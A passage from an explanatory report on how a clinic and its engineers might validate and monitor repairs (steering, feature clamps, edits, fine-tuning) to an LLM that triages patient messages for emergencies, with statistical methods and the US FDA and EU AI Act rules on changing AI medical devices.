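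A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same output when rerun, but randomly disturbing its activations can have the same effect as a repair. Switching off random concepts did so in Steerling-8B.

The study should therefore compare the repair directly with a random version of it. For steering, this comparison uses random directions at the same layer and strength. A single random direction could do well or badly by luck, so engineers should try many. With 19 random directions, a repair that is no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. For fine-tuning, a useful control is the same amount of training on ordinary messages without the corrections.

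The engineers should also test the old model with the best prompt they can write, for example by stating in it how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. They should spend as much effort on this prompt as on the repair. If the old model with this prompt catches as many emergencies as the repaired model, with no more false alarms, the clinic doesn't need the repair.

### Scoring each kind of error

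A single detection rate can hide large differences between types of emergency. Without any intervention, Steerling caught 8 of the 13 obstetric emergencies among the physician-written cases but none of the 4 overdoses in children. It also caught both cardiac emergencies, but because there were only two, the true detection rate could be as low as 22%. The clinic would need to collect extra examples of any rare emergency it particularly cares about.

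Clinicians should read a sample of replies from the original and repaired models without knowing which model wrote each one. A reply that flags a problem is little use if it then tells the patient to wait, and an automatic scoring program can misread replies. When Basu and colleagues changed only the program that scored Steerling's answers, the number of detections rose from 51 to 62 and the number of false alarms from 78 to 85. A clinic that scored the original and repaired models with different programs could mistake such a difference for the effect of the repair.

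### What can a test with no failures show?

Some mistakes should almost never happen, such as telling a patient to stop taking insulin. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the clinic therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a failure. If it finds one failure, it needs about 4,700 cases in total to support the same claim.

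Only cases in which the failure could occur count towards *n*. To show that the model misses fewer than 0.1% of emergencies, the clinic would need to test it on 3,000 emergencies without a miss, which would take about 50,000 unselected messages if 6% are emergencies. The bound applies only to messages like those tested, so it may not hold for a different group of patients.

### Behaviour that must not get worse

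A test that finds no significant increase in false alarms may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any deterioration is acceptably small. The clinic chooses a margin, the largest deterioration it would accept, and the repair passes only if the whole confidence interval for the deterioration is below that margin.

For false alarms on *n* harmless messages, the change and its standard error are:

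change = (added − removed) ÷ *n*

standard error = √(added + removed − (added − removed)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the change. These invented results use a margin of 2 percentage points:

| Harmless messages | False alarms added | False alarms removed | Change, in points | 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 188 | 5 | 3 | +1.1 | −1.9 to +4.0 | No |
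| 2,256 | 55 | 40 | +0.7 | −0.2 to +1.5 | Yes |

Neither increase is statistically significant, but only the larger test rules out an increase of more than 2 points. The clinic would expect 2,256 harmless messages among 2,400 if 6% were hazards.

The clinic should also set a limit for lost detections. Steering made Qwen miss 4 of the 65 emergencies it had correctly detected, or 6.2%, with a confidence interval from 2.4% to 14.8%. Because the interval extends above 10%, a clinic with a 10% limit would have to reject that repair or test it on more emergencies.

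A harmless repair is less likely to be approved if it must pass tests of many behaviours. If a repair that changes nothing has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it will pass all ten only about 35% of the time. The clinic can use larger tests or reserve strict margins for the behaviours that matter most.

### Rewording, patient groups and other tasks

Engineers should reword and reorder the test messages without changing the medical facts. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, shuffling the information clearly changed Claude's scores on one set of cases when it was given only the start of each case, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance when it was given the whole case. A clinic whose patients send several short messages should therefore test the model after each message as well as at the end.

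Five wordings of one message aren't five independent cases. Suppose a test has 100 emergency messages, each worded five ways, and a model gets 90% of the 500 versions right. The model could catch anywhere from 50 to 90 of the emergencies in all five wordings, depending on whether its 50 errors are spread over 50 messages or concentrated in 10.

To test for differences between patient groups, engineers can change the description of the patient and keep the rest of the case the same. Basu and colleagues ran this test on Steerling before any repair. The model caught 64 of the 132 hazards when the patient was described as Black, 59 of the same hazards when the patient was described as white and 49 when the patient was described as Hispanic. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy, but they used a chi-squared test, which treats the three versions as unrelated cases. McNemar's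 test would use the matching. The gap of 15 hazards between the highest and lowest counts is as large as the net gain from steering Qwen, so a repair could plausibly help one group and harm another.

The clinic should also test the model's other jobs and the behaviours most likely to change as side effects.

### Extra checks for each repair

Engineers should show that a feature causes the error before they clamp it. If a feature makes the model dismiss emergencies, the model should detect more of them when the feature's activation is lowered and fewer when it is raised.

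Engineers also have to show that the live system applies the clamp. Software that serves models often reuses stored results for the opening of a prompt, and if those results were stored without the clamp, the repair won't affect that part of the text. Engineers can log the feature's value before and after the clamp, and regularly send the system a few messages whose answers are known to change when the clamp is on. A log would have shown whether Basu and colleagues' clamps were ever applied to the model.

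Steering needs to be tested on separate development messages at a range of strengths, from zero up to the point where replies start to break down, with random directions tested at each strength for comparison. A strength is more trustworthy if slightly higher and lower ones give similar results.

When testing an edited model, engineers have to let it generate and end its own answers, because the usual tests supply part of the answer and cut off the rest. After each new batch of edits, they should also repeat the tests for all earlier edits. For a batch of 50 corrected drug facts, they might test each fact with the original question, four rewordings and five other questions about the same drug, for a total of 500 questions.

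Fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour, so it needs the widest tests of other behaviour and an audit of the training data. If a clinician checks 300 randomly chosen labels and finds no mistakes, the clinic can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Engineers should also look for near-copies of test messages in the training set and for cues, such as bleeding, that predict the right answer too reliably.

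### Running the repaired model silently

In a silent run, staff see only the old model's answers while the repaired model answers the same incoming messages in the background. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists this method, called shadow deployment, among those the US Food and Drug Administration is considering for medical devices that use generative AI. A clinic that receives 100 messages a day would need 24 days to collect 2,400. A clinician should review disagreements between the two models on the day they occur, because the repaired model may have found an emergency that the old one missed.

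A silent run can't show how staff would react to the new flags. If false alarms become common, nurses may start ignoring real ones. The clinic could therefore begin with a limited release in which nurses see the flags but still read every message.

### When to withdraw the repair

The clinic should decide in advance which results would make it return to the old model. Some would justify switching back immediately, such as a dangerous new kind of advice or evidence that the live system has stopped applying a clamp.

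Other problems can be found only by reviewing samples of messages. Before any repair, Qwen left 179 of the real messages in Basu and colleagues' study unflagged, and 9 of these (5%) were hazards. Suppose a repair lowers this rate to 3% in validation, and a clinician then reviews 300 random unflagged messages each month. About 9 hazards would be expected in each sample. If the repair still works as well as it did in validation, the chance of finding 15 or more in a given month is about 4%.

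If the clinic withdrew the repair whenever a monthly review found 15 or more hazards, a working repair would have nearly a 40% chance of being withdrawn within a year. A limit of 18 reduces that chance to about 6% but slows the response. If the rate went back to 5%, the clinic would take about four months on average to notice.

The clinic should repeat the validation after any further training, compression or change of model, because old behaviour can return even when most of the repair is still in the weights. It should also keep the old system ready to run and practise switching back to it.

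### US rules on changes to AI devices

If the triage software is legally a medical device, its manufacturer may need the FDA's permission to change it. Some devices reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an existing one. For those devices, 21 CFR 807.81 requires a new submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A repair that makes the software catch more emergencies is meant to have such an effect.

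Manufacturers can avoid a separate submission for each change by getting a predetermined change control plan approved. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of a marketing submission, which can be a 510(k), a De Novo request for a new type of device, or a premarket approval application for the riskiest devices.

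A plan for the triage software could describe a repair meant to reduce missed emergencies and include the validation study as the way to test it. The plan might not cover an unanticipated error. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new submission.

The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices is still a draft. The January 2025 version has recommendations for applications and for the design, development, deployment and maintenance of these devices (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing this guidance and drafting separate advice on generative AI are among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

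In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Its page states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the FDA will expect. According to Lenz, the paper considers testing devices on fixed benchmarks, confirming the results with real patient messages or clinicians, and repeating some tests after release. The current quality rules require verification after a design change, but the performance of generative AI may drift even when the design stays the same. The paper received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

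### EU rules on changes to high-risk systems

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices. A triage tool could fall into both groups, because Annex III lists systems for triaging patients in emergency healthcare. Under the amended Act, such a tool goes through the medical-device assessment, but there is no separate date for systems in both groups, so its developer would be wise to plan for the earlier date.

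Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) when a system is substantially modified. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in use is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The 2026 amendments left both provisions unchanged.

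A clinic that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system can also become its legal provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The amended Article 25 requires the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and to give it technical access for testing. These requirements don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

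For systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, the rules apply only after "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the condition as substantial modification, and recital 177 of the original Act treats the two ideas as equivalent in substance. An old triage tool could therefore be exempt from the new requirements for years, then become subject to all of them because of one repair.

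The amendments also affect the validation study. They extend the Act's provisions on testing in real-world conditions to medical devices, and they let developers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. Developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

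These arrangements may change again. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal to add AI requirements to the medical-device rules and make those rules the main law for AI devices.

### Does a run-time clamp count as a change?

A developer would have a weak case for treating a clamped model as the one that regulators or assessors approved, even though a clamp leaves the weights file untouched. The rules apply to the device or system, which includes the software that runs the model. The FDA's description of its guidance on change control plans refers to modifications of "AI-enabled devices", and the EU definition refers to a change to an AI system. A clamp that alters which patients the software sends to hospital changes how the device works.

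It is less clear whether the change is large enough to need a new submission or assessment. Under the US regulation, that depends on the change's possible effect on safety or effectiveness, and the regulation does not mention weights or activations. A clamp intended to correct missed emergencies would probably be large enough, while one that only removed a stock phrase from the greeting might not.

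The EU definition doesn't mention them either. It also leaves open whether a change that only makes the system more accurate "affects" compliance. The 2026 regulation is unclear about how to treat small design changes to systems already on the market. Under its recital 39, further units can be sold without new obligations as long as the design "remains unchanged", while a "significant" change triggers the full requirements.

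Neither the US regulation nor the EU definition specifies whether increasing the strength of a clamp or steering vector counts as a new change. A cautious developer would treat every setting as a new version, with its own record and validation results. The change plan could specify the permitted range of strengths and cover switching the repair off, since returning to the old model also changes the advice patients receive.
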